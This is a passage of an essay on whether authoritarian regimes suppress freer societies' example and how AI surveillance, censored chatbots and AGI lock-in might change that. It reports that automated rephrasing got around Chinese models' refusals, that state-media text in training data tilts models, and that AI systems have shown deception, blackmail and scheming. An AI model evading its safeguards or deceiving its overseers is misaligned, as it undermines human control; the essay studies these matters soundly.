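The cases below are better documented, and most are simpler. The last column shows whether the freer society stopped being visibly freer, not whether its critics fell silent.

| Target | Who acted | Who bore most of the cost | Who gained | Inside the rulers' own sphere? | Freer example removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naples, 1821 | Austria, backed by Russia and Prussia | Naples | Its king, and Austria | Yes | Yes, until a brief revival in 1848 |
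| Spain, 1823 | France, with the three powers' approval | France | Spain's king, and French royalists | Partly, as France's neighbour | Yes, for about a decade |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | The Soviet Union and four allies | The Soviet Union | Soviet, East German and Polish leaders | Yes | Yes, until 1989 |
| Hong Kong, from 2020 | China | Hong Kong's people, and China | The Chinese Communist Party | Yes, Chinese territory | Largely |
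| Finland, 1948–91 | The Soviet Union | Finland, in lost freedom of speech | The Soviet Union, and Finnish exporters | Partly | No |
| Critics abroad today | Dozens of governments, mostly separately | Exiles, and firms that lose business | The governments they criticize | Usually not | No |

Recent interventions to rescue an allied autocrat differ from action against a freer example. When Russian-led troops entered Kazakhstan in January 2022, for instance, no freer government had yet taken power there.

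### Naples and Spain

In January 1820 Spanish soldiers waiting to sail for South America mutinied, and by March King Ferdinand VII had accepted the liberal constitution of 1812. In July a military revolt in Naples forced the king there to adopt the same constitution. EBSCO's *Neapolitan Revolution* notes that the Neapolitans took inspiration from political changes in Spain and France, so other monarchs had evidence that revolts could spread.

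The Troppau Protocol of 19 November 1820 is the nearest thing on record to a treaty among unfree rulers against the example of freer states. Austria, Prussia and Russia drew it up at Troppau in Austrian Silesia. Under the protocol, a state that changed its government by revolution would lose its place in the European alliance. If the change endangered other states, the powers would bring the state back into the alliance, by force if necessary.

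But the protocol targeted revolts, not free institutions in themselves. The three powers did not propose to invade France, Bavaria or Baden, whose monarchs had granted constitutions, or to act against Britain, which was freer than Naples and had been free for much longer. They planned to act against Naples, a weak state whose army had just shown other armies that a revolt could succeed.

Each power also had its own purposes. Naples lay in the part of Europe that Austria dominated, and its revolt could easily have spread to Austria's Italian provinces. Prussia's king had little interest in helping his partners expand their influence. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Congress of Troppau*, the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, wanted a rule that would let Austria intervene but keep the tsar, his coalition partner, from using force.

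Britain refused to join. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, disapproved of the Neapolitan revolution, which a British memorandum blamed on a secret sect and disloyal soldiers. The memorandum, printed in Mächtekongresse's *Troppau Prot 7*, an Austrian edition of the congress papers, conceded that there might be danger "from the example of such an Event", but held that the danger did not threaten Britain's safety directly enough to justify taking part. Castlereagh accepted that Austria was in a different position and said Britain would not oppose it.

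In a despatch of 16 December 1820, Castlereagh wrote that Britain would not become one of the "armed Guardians of all Thrones" and gave several reasons why a general league would fail. A right to intervene would have to be reciprocal, so each great power would be opening its own territory to the others and letting them judge when intervention was necessary. English law forbade the king to bring in foreign troops without Parliament's consent. A monarch who signed might seem to be relying on foreigners to protect him from his own people. States outside the league might form counter-alliances, and countries that had just acquired constitutions might arm themselves out of fear and become more republican.

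The three powers had already withdrawn their formal signatures from the protocol in November and begun calling it a draft, after the British ambassador objected. Castlereagh repeated his refusal in a circular to British embassies, which he gave to Parliament in February 1821 and which is reprinted in Hansard's *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*. He warned that the principle might lead to far more interference in the hands of "less beneficent monarchs". But he also wrote that no government was readier than Britain's to uphold a state's right to intervene when its own security was seriously endangered. Britain's refusal kept the principle from becoming a general rule but did not help the Neapolitans.

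An Austrian army defeated the Neapolitan constitutional forces at Rieti on 7 March 1821, and King Ferdinand recovered absolute power. *The public debt in Naples*, an essay from the Rothschild Archive, describes how Metternich's government asked its bankers, the Rothschilds, to send someone to negotiate a loan for the king. Ferdinand needed much of the money to pay for the Austrian troops who stayed to protect him. Austria therefore removed a freer government in its sphere of influence and made the conquered population pay most of the cost.

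Intervening in Spain was harder because it was larger and far from Austria and Russia. At Verona in late 1822, the three Troppau powers promised France their support, and Britain again refused. France supplied the army and had the most to fear, since it bordered Spain and had many liberals of its own. *Francia y la «Revolución española» (1820-1823)* (2021) finds that events in Spain influenced French public debate in these years, while conspirators kept in contact across the border and opponents of the French monarchy attempted insurrections. The French government therefore faced subversion as well as Spain's example.

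French troops entered Spain in April 1823 and had restored Ferdinand VII by October. The French wanted him to grant a moderate constitution and an amnesty, but he took revenge on the liberals instead. France kept soldiers in Spain until 1828, at great expense.

The coalition did not last much longer. In July 1830 Parisians overthrew their king, and in August the Belgians rose against theirs. Tsar Nicholas I considered sending an army west, but that November he needed it to fight a revolt in Poland. The powers eventually recognized the new governments in France and Belgium. The coalition had worked against two weak countries, in each case because a powerful neighbour had its own reasons to invade.

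### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968, and within a few months censorship had largely collapsed. Czechoslovakia still had no competitive elections, but its newspapers printed things that could have put an editor in prison in Warsaw or East Berlin.

Dubček kept promising to stay in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, was much less obedient. He had established relations with West Germany in 1967 without Moscow's approval, and he condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But he tightly controlled his own people, and Soviet troops did not invade Romania. This roughly fits the idea that Soviet leaders feared freedom within allied countries more than disobedience in foreign policy. Geography is the main reason to be cautious about that conclusion, since Czechoslovakia bordered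 West Germany and had no Soviet troops stationed in it, whereas every country that bordered Romania was communist.

The pressure to suppress Alexander Dubček's reforms in Czechoslovakia came partly from the Soviet Union's smaller allies. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, faced student protests in March 1968 where some of the crowd chanted that Poland was waiting for its own Dubček, clear evidence that the Czechoslovak example was influencing Poles. Walter Ulbricht of East Germany also pressed early for harsh measures, partly because West Germany refused to recognize his government and he worried that it would be more isolated if Prague established relations with West Germany.

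Leaders of the Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria met in Warsaw on 14 and 15 July 1968. *The Prague Spring 1968* (Navrátil et al., 1998) includes minutes of the meeting. Hungary's János Kádár was the most hesitant, and East Germany's Walter Ulbricht told him that if the West got control of Czechoslovakia, Hungary would be next. The five then sent Prague the Warsaw Letter, in which they complained that the Czechoslovak party had lost control of the press, radio and television, said that hostile forces might tear the country out of the socialist community, and concluded that this was no longer Czechoslovakia's affair alone.

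The letter was written to justify pressure on an ally, so it emphasized a threat from the West that all five could invoke. Soviet internal records are better evidence of the example's effect. The historian Mark Kramer has used party documents and the diaries of Petro Shelest, the party leader in Soviet Ukraine, to show how worried Shelest was about ideas crossing the border. Ukrainian-speakers in eastern Slovakia had their own newspaper and radio programmes, which people in western Ukraine could follow. Shelest became one of the strongest advocates of invasion in the Politburo.

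The invasion of Czechoslovakia began on the night of 20 August 1968. The Soviet Union supplied most of the soldiers and bore most of the cost. Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria sent smaller forces, and almost all East German troops stayed on their own side of the border. Gomułka and Ulbricht got the result they wanted at little expense. Soviet generals had wanted troops stationed in Czechoslovakia, and tens of thousands remained there until the early 1990s.

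The records show fear of Czechoslovakia's example, a freer version of communism that Polish students and Ukrainian officials could imagine adopting without a revolution. Soviet leaders had lived beside free, capitalist Finland for decades without invading it again. A reforming communist party may have frightened them more than a prosperous democracy did, because their own officials could copy it.

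Gustáv Husák, who replaced Dubček in April 1969, restored censorship and expelled hundreds of thousands of people from the party. This removed the example of Dubček's reforms from the newspapers, but people still remembered it. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov answered "Nineteen years" when a reporter in Prague asked him in 1987 what separated Gorbachev's reforms from Dubček's.

### Hong Kong

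When Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, China promised that the city would keep its own system for fifty years. The city had independent courts, a free press and partly free elections. Mainland Chinese could see this when they visited, and they made about 50 million trips there in 2018 alone. Beijing tolerated this for more than two decades, though it complained about foreign influence and sometimes seized people it regarded as enemies, including booksellers who sold gossip about Chinese leaders.

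In June 2019 huge crowds in Hong Kong protested against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Organizers of the largest march claimed that two million people took part, in a city of seven and a half million. In November opponents of the government won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. China's legislature imposed a national security law on the city on 30 June 2020. In 2021 it cut the directly elected seats in the city's legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and required officials to vet every candidate. *Apple Daily*, the most popular opposition newspaper, closed in June 2021 after the authorities arrested its executives and froze its money.

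The suppression in Hong Kong has continued. In November 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition politicians and activists to up to ten years in prison for organizing an unofficial primary election. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to disband in December 2025. In February 2026 a court sentenced Jimmy Lai, the 78-year-old founder of *Apple Daily*, to 20 years.

The timing suggests that Beijing feared a revolt on its own territory much more than the example of ordinary life in Hong Kong. Mainland censors at first hid the protests, but by August 2019 state media were showing petrol bombs and broken windows, and many mainlanders seem to have disliked what they saw. If the party had thought that contact with a free Chinese city would turn mainlanders against it, it would have had a strong reason to restrict those 50 million trips. Its leaders also talked constantly about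 separatism and foreign interference, and they would probably have wanted to crush an uprising in Hong Kong even if it had inspired nobody on the mainland.

China needed no partners to impose the national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, because it already had sovereignty there and no foreign army was going to stop it. Other governments did offer verbal support. On the day the law took effect, Cuba read out a statement at the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of 53 countries that supported it, while 27 countries criticized it. The United States imposed sanctions on officials and ended Hong Kong's special trade status, and Britain opened a visa route that more than 150,000 people have used.

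After the suppression of Hong Kong, mainlanders could still look to Taiwan as a free Chinese-speaking society. The suppression also hurt Beijing in Taiwan, which it had long offered a version of Hong Kong's arrangement. In January 2020 President Tsai Ing-wen, whose campaign pointed to the Hong Kong protests as a warning, won re-election with 57 per cent of the vote. Castlereagh had expected threats of intervention to harden the states that felt threatened, and something like that happened in Taiwan.

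### Finland's silence

The Soviet Union tried to conquer Finland in 1939 and took heavy losses. After the Second World War it settled for territory, reparations and a 1948 treaty that obliged Finland to resist any attack through Finnish territory by Germany or its allies. Finland kept free elections and a market economy.

In exchange, Finnish politicians, editors and publishers avoided offending Moscow, usually without being asked. In 1958, Soviet officials disliked a new coalition government in Helsinki, so they withdrew their ambassador and suspended trade talks. The government resigned within months. Urho Kekkonen, president for a quarter of a century, publicly scolded newspapers for endangering relations with the Soviet Union. In 1974 the Finnish company Tammi decided not to publish Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, an account of the Soviet prison camps, and a Finnish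 translation appeared in Sweden instead. Finland also sent back many Soviet citizens who escaped across the border.

Some of this was ordinary prudence in a small country next to a very large one. It also came with profitable trade for Finnish firms, and by the early 1980s about a quarter of Finland's exports went to the Soviet Union.

Moscow had persuaded Finns to say less about Soviet prison camps, but Finland was still visibly free and increasingly rich. People across the gulf in northern Estonia, then part of the Soviet Union, could pick up Finnish television and understand much of it because the languages are related. They saw advertisements, full supermarkets and American serials. If Soviet leaders had worried mainly about this comparison, quieter Finnish criticism would have done little to help them. The policy makes more sense if they cared mostly about military security and open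 criticism.

Finland also counts against Arendt's belief that a totalitarian state must keep trying to eliminate the free world around it. Soviet leaders tolerated a free Finland for more than four decades after the Second World War, though they might have found this harder if Finland had been less accommodating.

### Critics abroad today

Governments now apply similar pressure to people and companies much further away, and China has the largest market to offer or withhold. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 peace prize to the imprisoned Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo, China froze political relations with Norway until December 2016, when Norway's government signed a statement that it respected China's social system and would not support actions that undermined China's core interests. In October 2019, the general manager of an NBA team tweeted in support of the Hong Kong protesters.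 Chinese state television stopped showing NBA games, and the league later estimated that it had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The penalties probably also influence many people who are never punished. Nobody knows how much self-censorship there is, because a film studio that drops a script about Tibet before anyone complains does not appear in any count.

Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical incidents of what it calls transnational repression between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. It attributed them to 48 governments acting in 103 countries, and 22 per cent of them to China. The count includes only cases that became public and excludes threats, online harassment and pressure on relatives at home, which are far more common. By July 2025 Hong Kong's police had offered rewards for the arrest of 34 activists living abroad.

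Rulers do cooperate to return each other's exiles, because it takes little effort. A government that wants an exile back often needs only the help of the police where he lives. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority, to China despite warnings that they might be tortured. The government that asks gets the benefit, and the one that helps can expect a favour in return. A joint invasion is much harder to arrange, because every dictator would gain from it whether or not he sent troops.

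Nearly all of this pressure concerns what people say about the regime, and most of the targets are its own former subjects. Norwegians went on voting and shopping as before, and China's rulers did not ask them to stop. Silencing exiles makes isolation more effective because it deprives a government's subjects of reporters who know their country and speak their language. But it does not change the free society itself, so anyone who can travel there or get a smuggled film can still compare that society with their own.

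## Whether AI would make a freer example harmless

A smuggled South Korean film endangers the Kim regime only if viewers can find others to act with, or if an officer who has watched it later refuses to shoot. An AI-entrenched regime is one that relies on AI in its surveillance, policing, administration or army enough to make overthrow from within much harder. Such a regime could prevent both outcomes even if it never found the film. No government has reached that point. Most of the evidence comes from China, where police and censors already use AI on a large scale.

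### Catching the first protesters

In Kuran's society of ten people, opposition grows from one person to nine because each newcomer brings in the next, so the police can halt it by arresting any one of the first few. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of identifying each of the first four in time. Their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. If software raised their chance of identifying each person to 50 per cent, their chance of catching at least one would rise to 94 per cent. In a real city, many people would be ready to join at each stage, so a single arrest would matter less, but the police would still gain most by acting early.

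Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether police software really does suppress protest. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police departments bought more of it in the three months after unrest, so a simple comparison would have made the software look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather. Thunder, rain and other conditions affect how likely unrest is, and the question was whether weather that favoured unrest produced less of it where the police already owned more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

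unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

"AI" is the amount of AI the local police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is how far conditions favoured unrest. All variables are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. The estimates were about 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, or by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no detectable effect. Neither did AI bought by other government offices, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities.

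This early result is imprecise, and the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to about half. The term a was also close to zero, which means that the software made hardly any difference to unrest in average weather but reduced surges. A successful revolt abroad is also a sudden shock, so this kind of AI might weaken the influence of a revolt more than it weakens slow-growing envy of a free neighbour. But none of the episodes endangered the Communist Party, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. The lockdown protests of November 2022 also spread even though Chinese police had plenty of this equipment.

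Later work has described surveillance systems more than it has measured their effects. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously looks for signs of instability. The authorities sometimes act on results that are merely probable, which could lead to many mistakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 in a city of ten million is an organizer, and software classifies people correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would flag 990 of the 1,000 organizers, along with nearly 100,000 innocent people. A totalitarian ruler may accept those errors, but if the police regularly arrest loyal people, loyalty offers less protection, and in Kuran's model that protection is one of the main reasons to stay loyal.

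*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including the Chinese platform and Russia's Sfera, which matches faces on Moscow's metro cameras. Authorities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel ran the other four. Some features that made abuse easier also appeared in democracies, such as staff who ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge. If free societies police themselves with similar tools, their example contrasts less with life under a totalitarian regime.

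### Forces that obey

Regimes have often fallen because soldiers and police held back, as they did in Leipzig in 1989 and Cairo in 2011. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out the repression. He imagines millions of armed drones, controlled by AI, that could defeat an army or follow every citizen. News of a revolt abroad could not spread doubt through such a force the way it does among colonels, who each wonder what the others will do.

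No state has such a force, and Amodei acknowledges that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Someone would also have to command it. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could then use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A dictator should worry too, since any of them might turn the drones on him. He could watch and reward a few commanders much more closely than a whole officer corps, but losing one would do him far more harm.

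The regime would also depend on the people who maintain the software. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and hired a larger share of them for skilled desk jobs. Engineers are more likely than patrolmen to read English or have job offers abroad. They resemble the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment, who trusted their government less after they started reading foreign news. Automation could therefore concentrate power among the people most exposed to a freer example. Caplan thought totalitarian rulers already had this problem.

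### What a censored chatbot leaves out

People in closed countries can increasingly ask chatbots about the outside world, but governments can censor the chatbots. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before public release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

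To see what such rules might do, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models at most 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so poor engineering can't explain most of it. The Chinese model that refused least also predated the new rules. But most of the models came out in 2023, and the comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

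In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a cleaner design. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government between requests.

| Setting or type of request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
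| The same activity in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| The same activity in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Helps people organize | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Even when requests supported the government, the Chinese models refused to help people organize more often (53.7 per cent) than they refused to help them express support (23.6 per cent). These figures are for questions in English. In Chinese, the gap between China and other countries was smaller, and the models evaded the question more often than they refused outright.

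The restrictions therefore seem to guard more against people organizing than against people comparing their country with freer ones. When asked how to organize a lawful petition, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities. A curious user could still learn from Kimi what Canadians may do, and infer from the refusal that people in China don't have the same freedom.

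A model often still contains the facts that censors want to hide. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English, including some about Tiananmen, but refused several of the same topics in Chinese. Another Chinese model, Qwen, gave 94 per cent of its Chinese answers a propaganda slant. Rewording a request can also get around a refusal. Liu and colleagues used an automated search for new phrasings and got the help they wanted in 74.5 per cent of the cases where Chinese models had first refused in English.

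A developer could keep forbidden knowledge out of a model by training it only on approved text, but the model would then be less useful to censors, because a model that has never read about the Tiananmen killings can't recognize a coded reference to them. Such knowledge is currently useful to the authorities. When Liu and colleagues had Chinese models sort the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled mere criticism as harmless to public order in 95.2 per cent of cases, if "harmless" means containing no call to organize. A police department could use the same ability to identify organizers.

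Some refusals are not deliberate. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but reported that a model sometimes declines because it lacks information about the person. Users who can reach foreign models have alternatives. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help to spread political claims, ten of nineteen models treated criticism of China much like any other political topic. But most people may never look for alternatives, as with Chen and Yang's free VPNs.

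### Propaganda inside foreign models

Users who get round the censorship are still not completely free of state media's influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), examined a large public collection of text that developers use to train AI models. About 1.6 per cent of its Chinese documents matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, rising to 24 per cent among some documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When the researchers trained an American model on as few as 6,400 extra state media documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time.

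Commercial models show a similar tilt. Human judges rated their Chinese-language answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than the English ones in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that answers in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and it concerns how models describe the user's own government. A chatbot that gives a Chinese reader a flattering account of the government in Beijing could still describe the one in Taipei accurately.

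Personalized propaganda would be harder to escape. Amodei fears that an AI companion could learn about someone over years and gradually shape all of their opinions. He is extrapolating from the hold that chatbots already have over some users, which is far from evidence that they could convert a whole population. But the companion wouldn't need to lie. In Huang's experiments, accurate news about foreign countries improved people's opinion of China if they had expected those countries to be doing better. A system with information about each person's beliefs could show true but disappointing statistics about America to people who admire it, and show none to people who already think it is poor.

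### Copies of a loyal adviser

Caplan's argument depends on successors who lose faith. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do more or less any intellectual work that people do, could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and pursue them for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how rulers could use AGI this way. They would write their aims into a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI authority over the AI that runs the police and army. They would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. Later versions would change as they learned, so the rulers would occasionally reload the original to check that the others were still following the constitution. MacAskill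 compares reloading the original to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Under such an arrangement, a Gorbachev could still become general secretary, travel to Italy and decide that the country needed free elections, but the security forces would not let him hold them. Forethought also imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. If this worked, Caplan's dilemma would disappear, because no important official could become demoralized. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes AI-enabled autocracy and the locking in of values among the great challenges that advanced AI would bring.

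The regime's security would depend partly on the goal its rulers gave the AI. An AI whose goal is to keep the party in power has no reason to change course when it learns that foreigners live better, but one whose goal is to give workers the best possible life might conclude that the party should lose power. A cautious dictator would choose loyalty to himself or the party, but the AI would then enforce the official ideology whether or not its promises came true.

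It may also be impossible to separate an AI's goals from its knowledge so neatly. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that change with experience, and an AI's might too. Reloading the original AI helps only if it can judge a world it has never seen. To do that, it has to learn about that world, which might change its values.

A dictator would have to trust these AI systems without fully understanding them. Amodei writes that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them is more an art than a science. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of the AI they build into their government. The argument is mainly legal and philosophical, and doesn't establish how likely that loss of control is. But copying would make any failure worse, because copies of one system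 share its hidden faults. If one copy refused an order, they might all refuse it, whereas human officers rarely change their minds all at once.

### Research without foreign travel

AI might also let a regime keep up with freer rivals without the foreign contacts that Caplan thought it needed, because the AI could do research at home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower in fields that depend on long experiments, such as drug development. A closed country with such AI would have less need to send its best students to Canada or Switzerland.

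China has already shown that spending on repression can produce some innovation. Beraja and colleagues followed facial-recognition firms after they won a first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Two years later, the firms had produced about 49 per cent more software than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. The study covers one industry in a country that trades with the whole world, so it doesn't show that an isolated state could do the same.

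A hermit state would have trouble developing its own AI because it would need advanced chips. In January, Amodei thought that even China was several years behind the United States in making them in quantity, and he noted that North Korea has no significant AI industry. Such a country could run a foreign model on imported chips, but the model would contain information about the outside world. The rulers could censor the version the public used, though their own planners would need accurate answers about foreign armies and economies, and would learn from those answers how far behind their country was.

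AI could reduce the need for travel without keeping the elite ignorant. Less travel may still help the regime, since in East Germany visits from westerners seem to have done more damage than television. An official who gets all their information from an AI system never has a long, frank talk with someone like Felipe González.

### A wider gap and new ways in

AI could also make free societies a more attractive example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it might greatly lengthen healthy life and give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. If only free countries achieved this, the contrast with totalitarian ones would be much starker. But South Koreans already have about thirty times the income of North Koreans, and raising that to three hundred times might add little to the South's appeal.

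Health could matter more than income, particularly to officials. A general in Pyongyang can import wine and cars, but if only a Seoul hospital can cure his daughter, he has a personal reason to want the border open. The regime might buy such treatments for a few thousand families, as dictatorships have long bought other luxuries. The regime would also gain if free countries handled AI badly. Amodei warns that AI could cause mass unemployment, which in a free neighbour would make a dictator's excuses more believable.

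Outsiders could use AI to reach closed populations too. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology may help people share information and resist. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though that would be deliberate subversion rather than the influence of a freer example.

A smuggled chatbot would be closer to an example. Liu and colleagues tested two downloadable models small enough to run offline on a good laptop. Someone who now carries television dramas across the Chinese border could carry one of these models, which, unlike a drama, could answer questions about wages, rents or what happens to people who insult the president. The user would need a suitable computer. They would also need a lot of courage, because the police search devices and AI would make the searches faster.

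### Complete and partial security

Forethought describes the purest case of a regime made completely secure by AI, in which a government designs its future citizens, most of them AI, to endorse their leader. It suggests that such a dictatorship need not be totalitarian, since nobody would have to watch people who were certain never to rebel. But if totalitarianism means control of belief, this would be the most complete kind. Either way, its rulers could let everyone see how free people lived without risking a rebellion. They might still want a free country's territory or fear its weapons, but they would no longer have to suppress it because of its example.

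If AI makes a ruler only partly secure, the ruler still has that motive. 80,000 Hours guesses that a ruler who had the technology for permanent control and tried to use it would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, partly because the rest of the world would resist. Partial security therefore seems much more likely. It would still weaken the motive, because AI would make censorship and policing more effective, and both cost less than a war.

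How much it weakens the motive depends on how far ahead the rulers look. Let d be the extra chance each year that the regime falls because a free example exists. The extra chance over n years is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose AI cuts d from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent a year. For a dictator who expects to rule for another 20 years, the total danger falls from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would hardly justify a war. But a dictator who expects to live for 1,000 years, or to leave loyal copies in charge for that long, would still face a danger of 9.5 per cent. By making such long rule possible, the technologies that reduce the yearly danger could also give rulers a reason to worry about very small risks.

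Some rulers might be safe but not believe it. A quiet country looks much the same whether its people are content, frightened or waiting for a chance to rebel, and nobody can be sure automated police would stop a national uprising until one happens. AI that reads private opinion could reassure a dictator, but only if he trusted it. His security chiefs would want to protect their budgets, so they would have little reason to tell him that the danger had passed. Caplan thinks Orwell's Party was paranoid, and a ruler that paranoid could attack a harmless neighbour. Forethought expects that people may one day be able to read an AI's goals directly. A dictator could then check that his machines were loyal, and he might be less afraid.

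Other rulers might trust their systems today but fear that those systems will fail later, through a software fault, a cyberattack or a rival's better AI. Amodei thinks the leading country could keep extending its lead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He wants a coalition of democracies to use that lead to contain autocracies. A dictator who read this would have good reason to fear the power of free states, even if his subjects hardly envied the people living in them.

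A ruler who relied on AI to stay in power might also fear free societies because of what could happen if his machines stopped obeying him. People who knew of a working free society would already have an idea of what should come next, as East Germans did in March 1990. Getting rid of that society beforehand would reduce this risk, but it would be very dangerous if the country had nuclear weapons or strong allies. Keeping spare copies of his software would be a much safer precaution.

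## Whether AI-entrenched regimes would combine against free states

A dictator who has automated his police and still fears a free country may be unable to get rid of it alone. Other dictators would presumably want it gone too, so he might look for partners. If AI had already made revolt nearly impossible in all their countries, a free society they conquered together might never recover.

This argument is hard to find in print as a whole. Orwell mentioned a combination of Fascisms in 1942 but did not explain it. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states could be almost as secure as a single one, but he does not describe them cooperating. The political danger he names on Econlib (2005) is movement towards world government. Recent writers on AI and world politics mostly expect the great powers to race each other.

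The argument that AI-entrenched regimes would combine against free states needs four premises. First, each regime loses something because free societies exist. Second, the regimes share that loss, so ending a free society would help all of them. Third, acting together would harm each regime less than the existence of free societies does. Fourth, each regime can trust its partners to do their part.

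AI weakens the premise that the example of free societies harms every totalitarian regime, since a regime that can stop any revolt has less to fear from its people's envy. The harm is also less widely shared than it seems, because people mostly compare their country with similar ones. South Korea embarrasses Pyongyang and Taiwan embarrasses Beijing, but Vladimir Putin would gain very little from the end of democracy in either place. If these rulers cooperated, they would more likely leave each other to deal with their own freer neighbours than fight a war together. Conquering one free country would also leave dozens of others, so a North Korean who could no longer envy South Korea might envy Japan, though probably less.

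### Sharing the cost

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how free riding, in which each member leaves the others to contribute, often keeps groups from doing things that all their members want. He thought small groups had a better chance, because one large member might gain enough to act alone, even if the rest benefited without contributing. The Soviet Union played roughly this role for Poland and East Germany when it invaded Czechoslovakia. Larger groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive.

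Since 2022, North Korea has sent Russia shells and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and Iran has supplied attack drones. Russia has given both countries money or other help in return, so their support doesn't show that either would make sacrifices just to end Ukraine's freedom.

Two regimes might combine against a free state when neither would act alone, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Each regime loses 3 units from the free state's example, and ending that example takes resources worth 4. Neither regime acts alone, because it would use 4 to gain 3. If they split the burden equally, each uses 2 to gain 3 and ends up 1 better off.

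The free state may also be useful to them. It buys their exports, and either regime might one day need it as an ally against the other. If that is worth 1.5 to each, joint action leaves each of them 0.5 worse off. The net gain to each regime is

L − V − C/2

where L is its loss from the example, V is what the free state is worth to it as a partner, and C is the total cost of ending the free state.

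| Situation | L | V | C | Net gain to each regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The free state is of no use to them | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It is useful as a trading partner or ally | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| AI makes the example less dangerous | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| AI also makes conquest cheaper | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| The same, but the free state is useful | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 |

AI therefore has opposing effects on the decision to attack. Automated police make the free example less threatening, which weakens the reason to attack, but automated armies could lower the cost of attacking so much that a weak reason is enough. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. In the illustration, once the loss has fallen to 1, joint action is worthwhile only if its total cost is below 2, even before counting the free state's value as a partner.

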